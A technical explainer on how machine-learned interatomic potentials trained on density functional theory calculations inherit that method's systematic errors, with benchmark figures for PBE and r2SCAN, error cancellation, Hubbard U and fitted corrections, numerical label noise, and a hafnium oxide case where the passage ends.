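# How AI Models Trained on Simulations Inherit the Simulators' Errors, and How to Detect It

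## What does an AI learn when its training data come from a simulator?

In much of physics and chemistry, AI models learn from calculations rather than measurements. A simulator (a program that calculates how a physical system behaves from approximate physical laws) produces millions of examples, and a neural network learns to reproduce them with a small fraction of the computation. The network may copy the simulator very closely, but copying doesn't correct the simulator's errors, so how well the network predicts the real world still depends on how accurate the simulator was. Researchers have measured these errors especially well for models that predict the energies of molecules and materials.

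Modellers train on simulations because measurements are scarce. A phase diagram, for example, maps which compounds are stable at which compositions. *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, a guide from the Materials Project, a large public database of calculated materials, explains that producing one experimentally is extremely slow because someone has to synthesise and characterise every phase in the chemical system. A calculation needs no sample, so it works as well for a crystal that nobody has made, and it gives the same answer when repeated with the same settings. But large simulated datasets take a lot of computing time. Berkeley Lab describes OMol25, a dataset it built with Meta, as more than 100 million calculated molecular snapshots. *Meta introduces OMol25 and UMA, new open AI tools for molecular research*, in The Decoder, reports Meta's figure of more than 6 billion hours of supercomputing time,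 or roughly sixty hours per snapshot. Measured datasets are much smaller. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a set of models against experiment using reference values from databases covering 222 molecules and 44 solids.

### What density functional theory calculates

In principle the energy of a set of atoms follows from the Schrödinger equation for all their electrons at once. Solving that equation directly is out of reach for all but small systems, because the motion of each electron depends on all the others. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method, works instead with the electron density n, which gives the concentration of electrons at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density alone determines the lowest energy the electrons can have. Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham then split that energy into parts:

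E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + H[n] + Exc[n]

T is the kinetic energy of an imaginary set of electrons that have the right density but do not interact. V is the energy of the electrons' attraction to the nuclei, and H is the energy of the electron cloud's ordinary electrical repulsion with itself. A computer can evaluate these three without further approximation. The remaining energy is Exc, the exchange-correlation energy, and nobody knows its exact form.

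A functional is a rule that takes a whole function and returns one number. In this field, the word alone usually means the approximate formula that stands in for Exc, and the choice of formula is the main source of DFT's systematic errors. PBE, a 1996 functional named after John Perdew, Kieron Burke and Matthias Ernzerhof, uses the density at each point and how steeply it changes there. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing models of this kind learn from PBE calculations.

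The newer functional r2SCAN adds a third ingredient, the kinetic energy of the electrons at each point, which lets the formula adapt to the local kind of chemical bonding. Furness, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Numerically Efficient r2SCAN meta-Generalized Gradient Approximation*, derived it from an earlier functional, SCAN, which satisfies all 17 of the mathematical conditions on the exact answer that a formula of this type can meet. SCAN caused numerical problems in many programs. r2SCAN avoids most of these problems and keeps the most important conditions. An r2SCAN calculation takes about four times as much computation as a PBE one and comes closer to experiment on many properties, though not on all.

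### From structures to a trained model

A machine-learned potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model needs the same inputs as DFT: the atoms' positions and elements, and optionally the total charge and spin. The model takes less than a second to do what takes DFT hours. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, while DFT's grows as the cube of that number, so doubling the atoms makes DFT take eight times as long.

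*A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (Kaplan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MatPES, a dataset that illustrates how a model trained on simulations is made.

To choose structures, Kaplan and colleagues took 281,572 crystal structures and enlarged copies of them from the Materials Project and simulated how their atoms move at room temperature, which gave about 281 million snapshots. DFT would have been far too slow, so they calculated the forces with an existing machine-learned potential. That potential was itself a product of DFT, so earlier DFT calculations influenced which arrangements of atoms appeared in the snapshots. They then used a clustering procedure to group similar snapshots and kept the one with the fewest atoms from each group to save computing time. Adding undisturbed crystals brought the total to 504,811 structures.

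The team then computed the labels, which are the values the model has to reproduce. For each structure, they held the atoms still and ran DFT to obtain the energy, the force on every atom and the stress on the crystal. They did this with both PBE and r2SCAN, and the dataset holds 434,712 PBE calculations and 387,897 r2SCAN ones.

The team then split the data at random: 90% for training, 5% for validation during development and 5% for a final test. Training adjusts the parameters of a network to shrink a loss, which for potentials of this kind looks roughly like this:

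loss = a × (energy mismatch) + b × (force mismatch) + c × (stress mismatch)

Each mismatch is the difference between the model's output and the DFT label, and the modeller picks the weights a, b and c. The expression contains no measured values.

On the 5% of the data set aside for testing, the predictions of one of the networks, TensorNet, differed from the PBE energies by an average of 36 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, the usual unit of energy at this scale). Users then apply the trained model to shift the atoms of a proposed crystal until the forces vanish, calculate how stable or stiff the result is, or follow the atoms over time to find a melting point. These tasks can take thousands or millions of force evaluations, which is why people want a fast copy of the simulator.

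The whole enterprise has grown very quickly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, list the sizes of successive models, the last of them their own:

| Model | Year | Training structures | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 2022 | 0.19 million | 0.23 million |
| CHGNet | 2023 | 1.58 million | 0.41 million |
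| eqV2 | 2024 | 113 million | 86 million |
| UMA (medium) | 2025 | 459 million | 1.4 billion |
| MatRIS-MoE (large) | 2026 | 473 million | 11.5 billion |

Increasing the size of a model or its training set helps less than the table might suggest. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) examines the ten best models on Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard for predicting stable crystals. They range from 5 million to more than 700 million parameters, yet the smallest scores only about two percent below the best. In *Atoms that Matter*, Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026) trained models on less than 1% of OMat24, the largest materials dataset, which has over 110 million structures. These models' formation energies differed from the DFT values by 63 to 74 meV per atom, compared with 56 for a model trained on the full set. The other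 99% of the calculations therefore brought the predictions somewhat closer to DFT, but they could not correct DFT's own errors, since they all came from the same simulator.

Most literally, such a model learns a particular functional with particular settings. UMA takes an extra input that selects which of five sets of DFT settings to imitate. PFP, the potential of Shinagawa and colleagues, has a similar switch, and they write that it lets one model learn "multiple, mutually contradictory energy surfaces" with high accuracy. For the same atoms, changing the switch changes the energy the model returns, and at most one of those energies can be right. Chorna, Malosso and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling*, met the same difficulty when they pooled most of the open collections into one of almost 1.7 billion structures. They kept the structures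 but discarded every calculated property, partly because values computed with different settings could not be made consistent.

### Fit error and simulator error

Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe machine-learned potentials as stand-ins for the Schrödinger equation "or its density functional theory (DFT) approximations". A good deal hangs on that "or". For any single prediction,

prediction − truth = (prediction − simulator) + (simulator − truth)

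The first bracket is the fit error, the difference between the model's output and what its simulator would have given. The second is the simulator error. An error is inherited when the model reproduces the simulator error because it was in the labels. The equation only divides the total error into two parts, so it holds for any model and any simulator.

Suppose a compound's true formation energy (its energy relative to the pure elements) is −1.50 eV per atom and DFT gives −1.38, a simulator error of +0.12. One model predicts −1.36, so its fit error is +0.02 and its total error is +0.14. A second model predicts −1.42. Its fit error is −0.04, twice as large, but it partly cancels the simulator error, so the total error is +0.08. The second model is therefore closer to the true value even though it matches DFT less well, and training it until it matched DFT perfectly would raise its total error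 to +0.12. This cancellation is not reliable, because the fit error on the next compound may well have the same sign as the simulator error.

*Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (Shintani, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) compares PFP's predicted formation energies with measured ones. For crystals made of elements that the previous version covered, PFP in its r2SCAN mode was off by 81 meV per atom on average, and the Materials Project's r2SCAN calculations for the same crystals were off by 80. For crystals containing newly added elements, PFP was off by 93 and the Materials Project calculations by 84.

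The 1 meV difference between 80 and 81 is not the fit error, because averages of absolute errors do not add the way signed errors do. Root-mean-square errors are easier to reason about. If the simulator error and the fit error are unrelated, their squares add, so a simulator error of 80 meV and a fit error of 20 meV give a total of √(80² + 20²), or about 82 meV. Halving the fit error to 10 meV lowers the total only to about 81 meV, so even a large improvement in the fit may hardly show in a comparison with experiment. Some of the 80 meV also comes from sources other than the functional. The calculations are for absolute zero and leave out atomic vibrations, while the measurements are for ordinary conditions and have errors of their own.

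### Why a held-out test is circular

Testing a model on data kept out of its training is a sound way to catch a model that has merely memorised its examples. But when the held-out values come from the same simulator as the training values, the test score is the average difference between the model's predictions and the simulator's values. The true values don't enter the calculation, so the score would be the same whether the simulator's error was zero or enormous.

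When Kaplan and colleagues trained and tested TensorNet on the PBE data in MatPES, it missed the held-out energies by 36 meV per atom. When they used r2SCAN for both, it missed by 34. The two models make different predictions because PBE and r2SCAN give different results, but their test errors are nearly equal, so a chemist couldn't use those errors to choose between them.

A change of labels can also make a good score collapse. CHGNet, trained on an older dataset called MPtrj, missed the validation energies from that dataset by 30 meV per atom and the MatPES test energies by 698. Kaplan and colleagues put the exceptional size of the second figure down to the mixture in MPtrj of plain PBE with PBE plus a Hubbard U, an energy correction added to DFT for certain transition metals. (MatPES also contains more strongly distorted structures, which makes it a harder test in any case.)

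Miret, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough*, point out that modellers often judge potentials against DFT, while the designers of new functionals judge DFT against a more computationally demanding quantum method called coupled cluster, and others check coupled cluster against experiment. Each comparison is reasonable, but a reader can mistake a potential's error against DFT for its error against experiment. For instance, Wood and colleagues list an error of 10 to 20 meV per atom as an approximate target for practical usefulness on materials, and one version of UMA reaches 17.4 meV per atom on a standard set of crystals. That error is measured against DFT labels computed with the PBE functional, which can itself differ from experiment by more than 17.4 meV per atom.

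People sometimes say that a model like this confidently believes its simulator's mistakes. This is reasonable if they mean only that the model gives a prediction without any warning, or with an error bar that measures its likely error against the simulator rather than against the real world. The usual error bars are of this kind, according to Kellner and colleagues, since they estimate how closely the model matches its DFT reference. This sense of "confident" implies nothing about the model's inner states, and it applies equally to a straight line fitted to readings from a badly zeroed thermometer.

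### Energy above the hull

A compound can have a favourable formation energy and still be unstable if its atoms could lower their energy further by rearranging into other compounds. Searches for new materials therefore depend especially on the energy above the hull, which is how far a compound's energy lies above that of the most stable combination of those other compounds.

An example with two elements, A and X, shows how this works. The pure elements have zero energy by convention, and in this example the only known compound, AX, has a formation energy of −1.00 eV per atom. A proposed compound, A3X, has a formation energy of −0.45 eV per atom. Four atoms of A3X could instead form one unit of AX (two atoms) and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of (2 × −1.00 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.50 eV per atom. On a graph of energy against composition, this value is directly below A3X, on the straight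 line from A to AX. Such lines between stable phases form the convex hull. A3X is 0.05 eV, or 50 meV, per atom above the hull, so it is predicted to tend to decompose. At −0.53 eV per atom, it would be 30 meV below the old line and predicted to be stable, and the hull would have to bend down to include it.

Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* treats an energy above the hull of more than 200 meV per atom as very large, but offers that number only as a guide because the technique has "known systematic errors". Small values need the most care because they are differences between much larger energies. Suppose DFT gets A3X exactly right at −0.45 eV per atom but places AX at −0.88, an error of 0.12. The line from A to AX then passes through −0.44 at A3X's composition, which puts A3X 10 meV per atom below the line and makes it appear stable and worth trying to make. A machine-learned potential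 that reproduced these DFT energies perfectly would give the same result.

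## What does density functional theory get wrong, and by how much?

An error of 0.12 eV per atom, like the one in the energy of AX, is ordinary for an uncorrected PBE calculation. PBE's errors also tend to have the same sign across whole classes of materials, so they do not average out over a large dataset. *Testing the r2SCAN density functional for the thermodynamic stability of solids* (Kothakonda, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes systematic errors from random ones by comparing the mean error with the mean absolute error. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the first but not in the second. If the two are equal in size, every error has the same sign. If the mean error is close to zero, the errors are essentially random.

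Javed, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *Exchange-Correlation Functionals in 2D Materials*, trace the failures of PBE and similar functionals to self-interaction, a missing jump in the potential when the number of electrons changes, and a treatment of correlation that covers only short distances. Functionals like r2SCAN reduce these flaws but do not remove them.

### Self-interaction and delocalisation

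The term H in the DFT energy is the energy of the electron cloud repelling itself. A hydrogen atom's single electron has nothing to repel it, but H is not zero because the formula treats the electron as a cloud whose parts repel each other. The exact Exc would cancel all of this spurious energy. PBE and r2SCAN cancel only part of it, and the remainder is the self-interaction error. Spreading an electron out lowers the remaining energy, so the calculations spread electrons over too many atoms, which physicists call delocalisation error.

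Suppose one electron can sit on either of two identical atoms that are far apart. The energy should be the same whether the electron is wholly on one atom or half on each. But PBE gives fractional charges too low an energy, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) illustrates. It therefore favours splitting the electron between the atoms. Hartree–Fock, an older method that cancels self-interaction exactly but neglects correlation between electrons, errs in the opposite direction.

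The best-measured symptom is the band gap, the energy it takes to lift an electron in a semiconductor or insulator into a state where it can carry current. For a solid with N electrons,

gap = [E(N−1) − E(N)] − [E(N) − E(N+1)]

which is the cost of removing an electron minus the energy recovered by adding one. In practice most people read the gap from a single calculation, as the difference between the highest filled level and the lowest empty one. Even with the exact functional this shortcut would give too small a gap, according to *Semilocal exchange-correlation potentials for solid-state calculations* (2019), because the exact potential jumps when the solid gains an electron and the shortcut leaves the jump out. PBE has no such jump in solids at all.

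The same review reports that PBE's gaps were 1.0 eV too small on average over 472 solids, with a mean absolute error of 1.1 eV, or 46%. It also covers a set of 76 solids that includes oxides such as NiO and FeO, whose d electrons interact strongly. For that set, the mean error was −1.99 eV and the mean absolute error was 1.99 eV, so practically every gap was too small. *Approaching the Basis Set Limit in Gaussian-Orbital-Based Periodic Calculations with Transferability* (2021) lists a PBE gap of 0.66 eV for silicon, where experiment gives 1.17 eV, and of 0.00 eV for germanium, where experiment gives 0.74 eV. PBE therefore predicts that germanium, a semiconductor, is a metal.

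Newer functionals help somewhat. *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) reports mean errors of −1.66 eV for PBE, −1.26 eV for r2SCAN and −0.62 eV for HSE06 on a set of 24 solids. HSE06 is a hybrid functional, meaning that it replaces part of PBE's exchange energy (a quarter, at short range) with the Hartree–Fock value. This cancels more of the self-interaction, but hybrids take at least ten times as much computation as PBE, so the large materials datasets don't use them.

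Errors in the electronic structure also affect energies and structures, so they matter for a machine-learned potential even though it predicts energies and forces, not band gaps. *Lattice dynamics and structural phase stability of group-IV elemental solids* (2026) links the false metallic state of germanium and tin to crystal dimensions that PBE strongly overestimates. *Accuracy of density functional theory in predicting formation energies of ternary oxides* (Hautier, Ong and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar case in CeAlO3, where cerium has an electron in a compact f orbital. PBE puts the energy of forming CeAlO3 from its two parent oxides at +4 meV per atom, while the measured value is −130 meV per atom. PBE also predicts that the compound is a metal, though it is actually an insulator, and Hautier and colleagues think this probably explains the wrong energy.

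Compact d orbitals cause the same trouble in iron, cobalt, nickel and their neighbours, even with r2SCAN. *Reducing Self-Interaction Error in Transition-Metal Oxides with Different Exact-Exchange Fractions* (Gopidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an r2SCAN band gap of 0.85 eV for CoO, against a measured 2.40 eV. It also reports that, for 18 reactions in which a metal oxide takes up more oxygen, r2SCAN always overestimated the energy released. The average error was 1.09 eV per O2 molecule, when the reactions really release about 3.8 eV. On magnetism, r2SCAN is less accurate than PBE. Kothakonda and colleagues found that it overestimates the magnetisation of iron by 24%, whereas PBE underestimates it by 1.8%.

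### Missing dispersion forces

Two neutral objects attract each other weakly even when their electron clouds do not overlap. The electrons in one shift for a moment, the uneven charge pulls on the electrons in the other, and their motions become correlated. These dispersion forces, a kind of van der Waals force, hold together the layers of graphite and the molecules in many molecular crystals. PBE calculates Exc point by point, so nothing in the formula connects separated regions, and it tends to leave weakly bound layers too far apart.

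Dispersion can determine which structure has the lowest calculated energy. The Open Quantum Materials Database, a public collection of nearly 300,000 DFT calculations, gives the wrong lowest-energy structure for solid phosphorus. The real structure consists of layers that interact mainly through van der Waals forces.

r2SCAN includes some attraction at intermediate distances. Even so, it makes the layered crystal CoI2 7% too large in volume, according to Kothakonda and colleagues. When they added rVV10, a separate term for long-range correlation, the error fell to 1.6%. The problem also turns up in soft metals. SCAN, the parent of r2SCAN, overestimates the volumes of potassium, rubidium and caesium by 6 to 10%, an error that *SCAN+rVV10* (2015) attributes to missing long-range attraction between electrons just below the outermost shell.

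Adding a dispersion term takes little compute, but it doesn't improve every property. When Kothakonda and colleagues added the rVV10 dispersion term to r2SCAN, the mean absolute error in formation energy across 1,015 solids rose from 92 to 99 meV per atom, although the predicted crystal volumes became slightly more accurate.

### Oxygen molecules and oversized crystals

PBE overestimates the binding energy of an O2 molecule, which is roughly 5 eV, by about 1.0 eV. r2SCAN overestimates it by 0.2 to 0.3 eV, according to calculations by Gopidi and colleagues. These errors carry over to oxides, because chemists calculate an oxide's formation energy relative to the pure elements, including O2. If the calculated molecule is too stable, every oxide looks less stable than it is. An oxide with the formula MO uses half an O2 molecule, so PBE's error is about 0.5 eV per formula unit, or 0.25 eV per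 atom. That is twice the error in the AX example, before counting any error in the energy of the oxide itself.

In solids, PBE usually errs the other way and binds atoms too weakly. It lowers the energy wherever the electron density changes steeply, by an amount that suits free atoms better than solids. The atoms therefore release too little energy when they come together, and the calculated crystal is too large. Kothakonda and colleagues found that PBE overestimates volumes by 0.77 Å3 per atom on average, with a mean absolute error of 0.98, so most of the error is systematic. For r2SCAN the figures were 0.24 and 0.59. On a smaller set of 50 solids, *SCAN+rVV10* puts PBE's average error at about 3% in volume, or about 1% in length.

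### Formation energies against experiment

A 2015 study compared calculations from the Open Quantum Materials Database with 1,670 measured formation energies, the largest test of its kind at the time. The calculations used the PBE functional, with a Hubbard U correction for some oxides. Their mean absolute error was 96 meV per atom.

That number applies after the builders shifted the reference energies of 13 elements, including oxygen, nitrogen and chlorine, to bring the results closer to the measurements. Without any fitting, the mean absolute error was 136 meV per atom and the mean error was +105 meV per atom, so PBE mostly made compounds look less stable than they are. When the builders fitted every element, the mean absolute error fell to 81 meV per atom. They used the same measurements for fitting and testing, so the fitted figures slightly understate the error.

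The measurements themselves differed by 82 meV per atom on average for 75 compounds that appeared in both experimental databases. All 75 were intermetallics (compounds made only of metals), while the 1,670 compounds used to calculate the 96 included many oxides and halides. The 82 is therefore better compared with the error of PBE without fitting on intermetallics, which was 71 meV per atom.

If the two experimental databases are equally noisy and their errors are independent, each contributes about 82/√2 ≈ 58 meV, which would leave √(71² − 58²) ≈ 41 meV of the 71 for DFT. These assumptions are crude, and the noise is probably smaller for other materials. In the benchmark from which Kothakonda and colleagues took some of their data, two measured values for each of 228 compounds differed by an average of only 30 meV per atom. Measurement error therefore limits these tests, but it is too small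 to explain the errors of well over 100 meV per atom that PBE makes without fitting.

*Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) reports mean absolute errors of 164 meV per atom for PBE and 87 for r2SCAN across 1,234 compounds. The PBE figure is larger than the database's 96 mainly because Huang and colleagues used no fitted corrections, so it is fairer to compare it with the database's unfitted error of 136. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of compounds. More than a third of the measurements that the database's builders collected came from a source that covers only intermetallics, for which PBE is more accurate. In the 1,012-compound benchmark that Kothakonda and colleagues drew on, PBE's unfitted error averaged 250 meV per atom for compounds containing elements that are gases, such as oxygen and fluorine, and 138 for the others.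 A sample with more oxides and fluorides will therefore give PBE a larger average error.

The results for the newer functionals agree better with one another. Kothakonda and colleagues found an average error of 92 meV per atom for r2SCAN, and the other benchmark found 88 for SCAN, both without fitting. But the errors differ widely between classes of compound. For compounds made only of transition metals, Kothakonda and colleagues measured an error of 70 for PBE and 86 for r2SCAN, so PBE was more accurate even though it is older and needs less computation. For all compounds that contain a transition metal, r2SCAN had the smaller error, 97 against 137 for PBE.

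Huang and colleagues also compared the two functionals on 380,190 structures from MatPES. PBE and r2SCAN formation energies for the same structure differed by 107 meV per atom on average and by as much as 1.96 eV. The average difference was 181 meV for ionic compounds and 62 meV for covalent ones, so no single constant could convert PBE energies into r2SCAN energies.

### Why errors cancel between similar compounds

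The competitors that set a compound's energy above the hull are usually other compounds. Calculations for similar compounds tend to share the same errors. Suppose PBE places each oxygen atom in an oxide too high in energy by an amount δ, relative to O2. In the reaction

AO + BO2 → ABO3

there are three oxygen atoms on each side. Both sides are too high by 3δ, and the energy of the reaction is right whatever the value of δ.

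Real compounds come fairly close to this. Hautier and colleagues compared calculated and measured energies for 135 reactions in which simple oxides combine into an oxide containing two elements besides oxygen, using PBE with a Hubbard U on nine transition metals. They estimated that the calculation's errors have a mean close to zero and a standard deviation of 24 meV per atom. An earlier study they cite found a root-mean-square error of 240 meV per atom for reactions that start from the elements.

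The figure of 24 meV per atom is an estimate of DFT's own error with known problem cases excluded. The raw root-mean-square difference between calculation and experiment was 34 meV per atom. Hautier and colleagues then left out several large discrepancies that they traced to faulty measurements or the wrong crystal structure, left out the cerium compounds, and statistically removed the reported measurement error. Someone checking calculations against a handbook should expect a difference nearer 34 meV per atom.

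The benchmark of 1,012 compounds covers a wider range of chemistry, and its errors are larger. For 646 decomposition reactions (reactions of a compound into its most stable competitors), the mean absolute difference from experiment was 70 meV per atom for PBE and 59 for SCAN. In the 231 reactions that involved only compounds, both functionals were within about 35 meV per atom of experiment on average. The other 415 also involved a pure element, which removes much of the error cancellation, and the mean difference was 73 meV per atom for SCAN and roughly a quarter higher for PBE.

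The split matters because 63% of the 56,791 Materials Project compounds in the same analysis compete only with other compounds. For these, SCAN's large advantage in formation energies mostly disappears. But an error of 35 meV per atom can still move a compound across the hull, because many candidates lie within a few tens of meV of it.

Errors can also fail to cancel between quite similar compounds. In the reaction of BaO with TiO2, every compound is an oxide and the metals keep the same charge states throughout. Huang and colleagues report that PBE predicts Ba2TiO4 as the most stable product, whereas experiment and r2SCAN both give BaTiO3.

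### What Hubbard U and fitted corrections do

Hubbard U counteracts delocalisation in the d and f orbitals of particular elements. In its common form it adds

(U/2) × Σ n(1 − n)

to the energy, where n is the occupation of each orbital, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). The term vanishes when every orbital is either full or empty and is largest when orbitals are half full. With U = 4 eV, one half-full orbital raises the energy by 0.5 eV. The lowest-energy solution therefore shifts towards whole electrons on particular atoms, which usually widens the band gap as well.

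Adding U can greatly reduce errors in reaction energies. For reactions involving the metals to which they applied U, Hautier and colleagues found that it reduced the spread of errors from 69 meV per atom to 19. In the reaction that forms Fe2MnO4 from oxides of iron and manganese, the error fell from 355 meV per atom to 14. U reduced errors even in reactions where no metal changed its charge state.

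The drawback is that researchers have to choose U, generally by fitting it to measurements, and Gopidi and colleagues point out that a U fitted to oxidation energies may not reproduce band gaps or magnetic moments. In their tests, U values chosen for each metal cut r2SCAN's error in oxidation energies from 1.09 to 0.57 eV per O2, while a single value of 2 eV for all the metals cut it only to 0.78. Adding U did not improve the calculated band gap of Fe2O3, which went from 1.52 to 1.50 eV, against a measured 2.20.

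Adding U also gives poor results for metals and alloys. The Materials Project, whose PBE calculations have supplied training data for many models, therefore uses U for oxides and fluorides of certain transition metals but not for the pure metals or their alloys. As a result, the raw energies calculated with and without U are not directly comparable, and any model trained on both without an adjustment inherits the mismatch.

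Fitted corrections bring the scales together and also make up for errors such as the overbinding of O2. Wang, Kingsbury and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for quantifying uncertainty in DFT energy corrections*, describe the Materials Project's scheme. Each corrected element contributes a fixed energy for every atom of it in the compound. An oxygen atom in an ordinary oxide contributes −0.687 eV, and a vanadium atom in an oxide or fluoride −1.700 eV. For VO2 the total correction is

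−1.700 + 2 × (−0.687) = −3.074 eV

or about −1.02 eV per atom. That is roughly twenty times the 50 meV per atom by which A3X missed the hull.

Wang and colleagues obtained all the corrections in one fit to 222 compounds with measured formation energies. After correction, the mean absolute error was 51 meV per atom. They also calculated the uncertainty in each correction that results from measurement errors and the limited number of compounds. Most were 2 to 25 meV per atom of the corrected element. For VO2, the uncertainties combine to about 2.5 meV per atom of the compound if they are independent. This is far below the typical remaining error of 51 meV per atom because, as Wang and colleagues say, the calculation includes the uncertainty in the fit but not the error of the functional.

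Even these small uncertainties can change whether a compound is predicted to be stable. Sc2(WO4)3 is known to be stable, but the corrected calculations place it slightly above the hull. When Wang and colleagues constructed 50,000 phase diagrams with energies sampled within the fit uncertainty, its distance from the hull was 7 ± 7 meV per atom.

Corrections of this kind depend mainly on which elements a compound contains. They shift the energies of two crystal structures of the same compound by the same amount (unless, for example, the structures bond oxygen differently), so they usually cannot correct a wrong prediction of which is more stable. They also do little where errors already cancel. In the benchmark of 1,012 compounds, fitting the reference energies of the elements reduced PBE's error in formation energies from 196 to 100 meV per atom. It reduced the error for decomposition reactions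 involving both compounds and elements by only about 2 meV, and did not change the error for reactions involving only compounds.

### Numerical errors

All the errors described so far would remain even if a computer evaluated the functional perfectly. Real calculations add numerical errors, because programs replace integrals with sums over a grid of points, stop once the energy has nearly settled, and use approximations to save time. In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in several molecular datasets that modellers use for training.

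Kuryla and colleagues first checked whether the forces on each molecule's atoms add up to zero, as they must when nothing outside acts on the molecule. In one part of the ANI-1x dataset, only 0.1% of the structures had a net force below 1 meV/Å per atom, the level above which they expect significant errors in the individual forces. That part used a larger basis set (the set of mathematical functions from which a program builds the electrons' orbitals), which was supposed to improve the data.

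The team then took 1,000 random structures from each of four datasets and recalculated the forces with the same functional and basis set but stricter settings. The root-mean-square change in a force component was 33.2 meV/Å for ANI-1x, 26.9 for Transition1x, 4.8 for AIMNet2 and 1.7 for SPICE. A few extreme structures caused most of the change in Transition1x, and without them the change was 4.0 meV/Å. The best general-purpose potentials reach force errors of about 10 meV/Å, so the labels in the worst dataset are less accurate than the models people want to train on them.

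Crystal datasets can have the same fault. In a high-temperature subset of OMat24, 65% of the structures had net forces above the threshold, which Kuryla and colleagues traced to calculations that stopped too early. In OMol25, by contrast, the net forces were zero to within numerical precision.

Stricter settings remove numerical errors but take more computing time. They don't reduce the errors of the functional, and the net-force check can't detect those errors either, because perfectly converged PBE forces add up to zero just as the true forces do. A calculation can also pass the check despite numerical errors, since errors on different atoms may cancel.

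The sizes in the table are averages over a benchmark, except where the row names a single material.

| Property | Direction of error | Typical size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap, PBE | Too small | 1.0 eV (472 solids); 2.0 eV (76 solids, some with strongly interacting d electrons) | *Semilocal exchange-correlation potentials for solid-state calculations* |
| Oxidation energy of transition-metal oxides, r2SCAN | Too negative | 1.09 eV per O2 | Gopidi and colleagues |
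| Volume of layered CoI2, r2SCAN | Too large | 7% | Kothakonda and colleagues |
| Binding of the O2 molecule | Too strong | PBE 1.0 eV; r2SCAN 0.2–0.3 eV | Gopidi and colleagues |
| Crystal volume | Too large | PBE 0.77 Å3 per atom; r2SCAN 0.24 | Kothakonda and colleagues |
| Formation energy, no fitting | PBE mostly too positive; r2SCAN mixed | PBE 164 meV per atom; r2SCAN 87 | Huang and colleagues |
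| Reactions between oxides, PBE with U | Mixed | 24 meV per atom (standard deviation) | Hautier and colleagues |
| Forces in molecular datasets, numerical error only | Mixed | 1.7–33 meV/Å | Kuryla and colleagues |

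## How do errors in the calculations become errors in the model's predictions?

A short calculation shows why a model keeps its simulator's systematic errors however much data it learns from. Suppose the label for a structure x is

label(x) = truth(x) + b(x) + noise

Here b(x) is a systematic error, which depends on the structure and comes out the same each time someone repeats the calculation. The noise is random scatter that averages to zero. Training by least squares searches for the function f that makes the average of (f(x) − label(x))² as small as possible. If f(x) differs from truth(x) + b(x) by an amount d, the average squared mismatch at x is

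d² + (variance of the noise)

because the terms that multiply d by the noise average to zero. Training can change only d, and the best value for d is zero. A flexible enough model with enough data therefore converges on truth(x) + b(x).

If b is 120 meV per atom, the size of the error in the AX example, and the noise is 30 meV per atom, a single label is typically off by √(120² + 30²), or about 124 meV. Averaging over 100 labels cuts the noise to 3 meV and the total error to 120.04 meV. Another million labels would remove only the last 0.04 meV. Datasets rarely contain the same structure 100 times, but a network fits many similar structures with one smooth function, which averages out their noise in much the same way.

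A potential trained on many DFT forces can come closer to fully converged DFT than the individual forces do, because some of the numerical errors in those forces vary almost randomly from structure to structure and average out. The functional's errors don't average out, because they vary with the density and the bonding in a regular way that networks are good at learning.

There is some direct evidence for a floor of this kind. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, trained networks on the simulated properties of up to about 70,000 polymers, adjusted them with a few measurements, and tested them on other measurements. The theory they used puts an upper limit on the expected error of

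D × n^(−α) + C

where n is the number of simulated examples and D, α and C are constants. The first term shrinks as n grows, while C, which they call the transfer gap, stays. For refractive index and density, where the simulations agree closely with experiment, the error kept falling over the whole range of n. Their simulations overestimate specific heat because they neglect quantum effects, and there the improvement slowed beyond about 10,000 polymers. For thermal conductivity it levelled off.

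However, C measures b only imperfectly. The adjustment to real data removes part of the systematic error, and some of the floor may reflect the shortage of measurements, since the model had only 39 measured thermal conductivities to learn from. Minami and colleagues also suspect that random differences between simulation runs contribute to the floor.

### A wrong ground state for hafnium oxide

Hafnium oxide (HfO2) is an important material in microelectronics. Experiments established long ago that its lowest-energy arrangement of atoms, called the ground state, is a monoclinic crystal. In *A wrong ground-state structure of HfO2 predicted by machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a PBE-trained potential would predict this structure.

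They trained the potential on 8,500 configurations from PBE simulations of several crystal phases, at temperatures from 100 to 3,300 K. Its energies differed from PBE's by 1.43 meV per atom on average, which is a very good fit. They then searched for low-energy structures. A program generated random crystals with various symmetries, and the team used the potential to adjust each crystal's atomic positions and cell until the forces nearly vanished. They kept the lowest-energy results.

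The monoclinic crystal should have had the lowest energy. Instead, the search found a crystal with the symmetry group I41/amd, which, as far as Tang and colleagues know, nobody had reported for hafnium oxide. The potential put its energy 17 meV per formula unit below the monoclinic crystal's. That difference is less than 6 meV per atom, far smaller than PBE's typical error in formation energies, but it was enough to give the wrong ground state.

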